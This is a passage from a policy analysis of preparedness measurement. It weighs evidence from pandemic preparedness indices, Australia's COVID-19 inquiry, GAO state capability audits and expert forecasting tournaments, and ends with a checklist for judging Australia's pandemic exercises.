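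Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had generally suffered fewer deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score predicted. Several of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped produce the index, so they had an interest in the result, but both corrections are sensible.

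A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues, was less favourable. It found that preparedness scores did not usefully predict how many people caught the virus or what share of them died. A country's age profile explained almost half of the variation in the death rate among infected people. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did those with less corruption. The researchers calculated that, if trust were the cause, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40 per cent.

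Trusting countries differ from others in many ways, including inequality and the quality of public services, so trust itself may not explain their outcomes. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Plans and laboratories probably help, but only when leaders act and people cooperate. Officials can use a preparedness score to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory network, but should not use it to forecast deaths.

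### What Australia's inquiry found

Australia's independent inquiry into its COVID-19 response, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September 2023, concluded that acting early to suppress the virus had saved lives and protected hospitals. About 900 Australians died of COVID-19 in 2020, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the US excess death rate, about 36,000 Australians would have died a year. Policy doesn't explain the whole difference, since Australia is an island and had more warning than Europe did.

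People repeatedly told the panel that closing the international border was the most important decision. Experts' earlier advice against closing it was mainly about influenza, which spreads so quickly that border controls usually delay it by only a few weeks. The panel concluded that plans should cover every possible response, including those that seem unthinkable in normal times.

The panel also found failures that better planning might have prevented. Outbreaks in a small number of aged-care homes accounted for three-quarters of the deaths in 2020. Many staff worked in several homes, infection control was poor, and governments had written no pandemic plan for the sector. An exercise in a few homes would have cost little and might have revealed all three problems.

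Suppressing the virus also did harm. Researchers expect disrupted screening to cause another 1,186 deaths from colorectal cancer by 2030. That is far fewer than the number of people who would have died without suppression, though more than the number who died of COVID-19 in 2020. Australia also had no plan for the economic effects. Officials had to design JobKeeper, a huge wage subsidy, during the crisis, and people lost jobs because of the delay.

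An inquiry can explain how decisions were connected, which a statistical comparison cannot. But its members already know how events turned out, and they cannot observe what would have happened in 2020 if the border had stayed open. This inquiry's terms of reference also excluded decisions that states made on their own, including many of the lockdowns.

Australia may not be able to repeat its success in 2020. InDaily Queensland's *Lost trust challenge for next pandemic* (2024) reports that Australians have lost trust in authority and that governments therefore cannot count on using the same measures again. If the *Lancet* study is right about trust, Australia may now be less ready than it was in 2019, even with a new Centre for Disease Control. The panel wanted the centre to help review the country's preparedness every two years, and it would be sensible for those reviews to track public trust.

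### What audits can measure

Auditors can check preparedness before a disaster happens. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) examined how ten states hit by recent hurricanes, fires and floods had assessed their own ability to respond. FEMA requires these assessments from states seeking certain grants, and each state sets its own targets using standard wording. In one illustration, a state aims to start cleaning up 1,000 hazardous spills within a week, estimates that it could manage 600, and reports a capability of 60 per cent.

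The ten states said they could fully meet between 12 and 90 per cent of their disaster response targets, and five put the figure below 20 per cent. Half the states estimated that they had a third or less of the search and rescue capacity they wanted.

These figures are hard to compare because the states chose their own targets and, as GAO acknowledges, reported their own results. The state in the illustration could raise its score from 60 to 100 per cent by lowering its target to 600 spills. A state that sets ambitious targets can therefore score lower than one that sets easy targets. GAO did not reveal which state had which result because the assessments are for official use only, so residents cannot find out whether their state is the one that could meet 12 per cent of its targets.

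Even an accurate figure would measure capacity rather than results. Shelters with beds for 50,000 people can fail to save lives if officials open them two days late. In 2017, a team led by the World Health Organization judged that Australia's health system was highly prepared for emergencies, but in 2020 officials had to improvise hotel quarantine.

Capacity figures show that a state is unprepared more reliably than they show that it is prepared, because a state with no shelter beds will certainly fail to shelter people, but one with plenty may still fail. The audit is also relevant to the plan to make states lead disaster response. Six states told GAO that FEMA grants paid for between 42 and 74 per cent of their emergency management staff, so they could lose much of their capacity if the grants ended.

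Auditors could measure results more directly by running surprise tests. They might pick one target at random and ask the state to carry out a tenth of it that week. The federal government plans surprise tests for DNA suppliers, and a state emergency agency should be able to handle one too.

### How far to trust expert forecasts

Governments often have nothing better than expert opinion for assessing events that have never happened. To make it more reliable, researchers start with a precise question, such as whether nuclear weapons will kill more than ten million people within a given period. Participants first answer privately, so that a confident participant doesn't sway the others. They then read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The organisers usually report the median, because a few extreme answers barely affect it.

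If the outcome will be known soon, organisers can reward accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A person who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.04, while one who gave 30 per cent scores 0.49. For questions about the distant future, organisers sometimes reward people for predicting what other good forecasters will say, but those forecasters can agree and still be wrong.

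In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for several months. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

Superforecasters and specialists disagree partly because they use different methods. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened, which works well for elections but gives a low estimate for anything unprecedented. Specialists reason more from how a disaster could unfold, and a vivid mechanism can make an event seem more likely than it is. People who already think a danger is serious are also more likely to specialize in it.

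Track records have not settled the matter. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but both groups were badly wrong. Being good at predicting AI progress also does not necessarily make someone good at predicting wars.

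Waiting for events won't soon show which forecasts are right either. The specialists' forecasts imply about a 95 per cent chance of 20 years without a nuclear catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply about 99 per cent. Twenty years without one would therefore be almost equally consistent with both.

Forecasts of what a policy would achieve are weaker still, because nobody can score them even afterwards. If nuclear-armed states build a crisis network and avoid war, no one will know whether they would have avoided it without the network. The same is true of the forecast that DNA screening and AI safeguards would remove most of the biological risk that AI adds. Participants often have to assume that governments will implement a policy competently, which may not happen. Asking more experts doesn't help much if they have all read the same few studies. A consensus can also be wrong, as the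 advice against closing Australia's borders was.

Such forecasts can still help a government choose which cheap measures to try first, especially when specialists and superforecasters rank them in the same order. Organisers could make the forecasts more useful by adding questions that can be checked soon, such as what share of dangerous test orders DNA suppliers will catch in 2028. Forecasters who do well on these would deserve more attention when they answer questions that nobody can check.

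### A checklist, applied to Australia's pandemic exercises

An official can judge most preparedness measures by asking five questions. The table applies them to Australia's pandemic exercises and stress tests between 2006 and 2019.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated aim:** did officials decide in advance what success would look like? | Cumpston had six objectives with indicators. The health department's 2017 exercise schedule gave no objectives. | Good at first, then poor |
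| **Measurable capacity:** is there a number that an outsider could check? | The government said its antiviral drugs could cover 44 per cent of the population. Cumpston's recommendations did not set a number of patients or weeks that the system should handle. | Partial |
| **Test under stress:** did the test go beyond what people expected to manage? | Cumpston simulated depleted supplies, but participants had months of notice and played for four days. | Partial |
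| **Published result:** can the public read what went wrong? | The government published the Cumpston report. The minister didn't see the 2018 stress test findings until the pandemic had begun. | Good at first, then poor |
| **Corrections made:** did anyone fix the problems and test again? | The Cumpston plan had no completion dates. By 2017 the department had made progress on six of 18 lessons from the 2014 exercise. | Poor |

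The last question matters most. Running Exercise Cumpston again would cost about A$7 million in today's money, which would be worthwhile if it prevented slightly more than one death in expectation. But an exercise prevents deaths only if people change something afterwards, and Australia put far more effort into finding problems than fixing them.

A government could correct this cheaply by giving every recommendation an owner and a deadline, having the national auditor publish progress after a year, and repeating the parts of the exercise that went badly. The United States could apply the same rules to the exercise that the 2022 act requires, if FEMA holds it.
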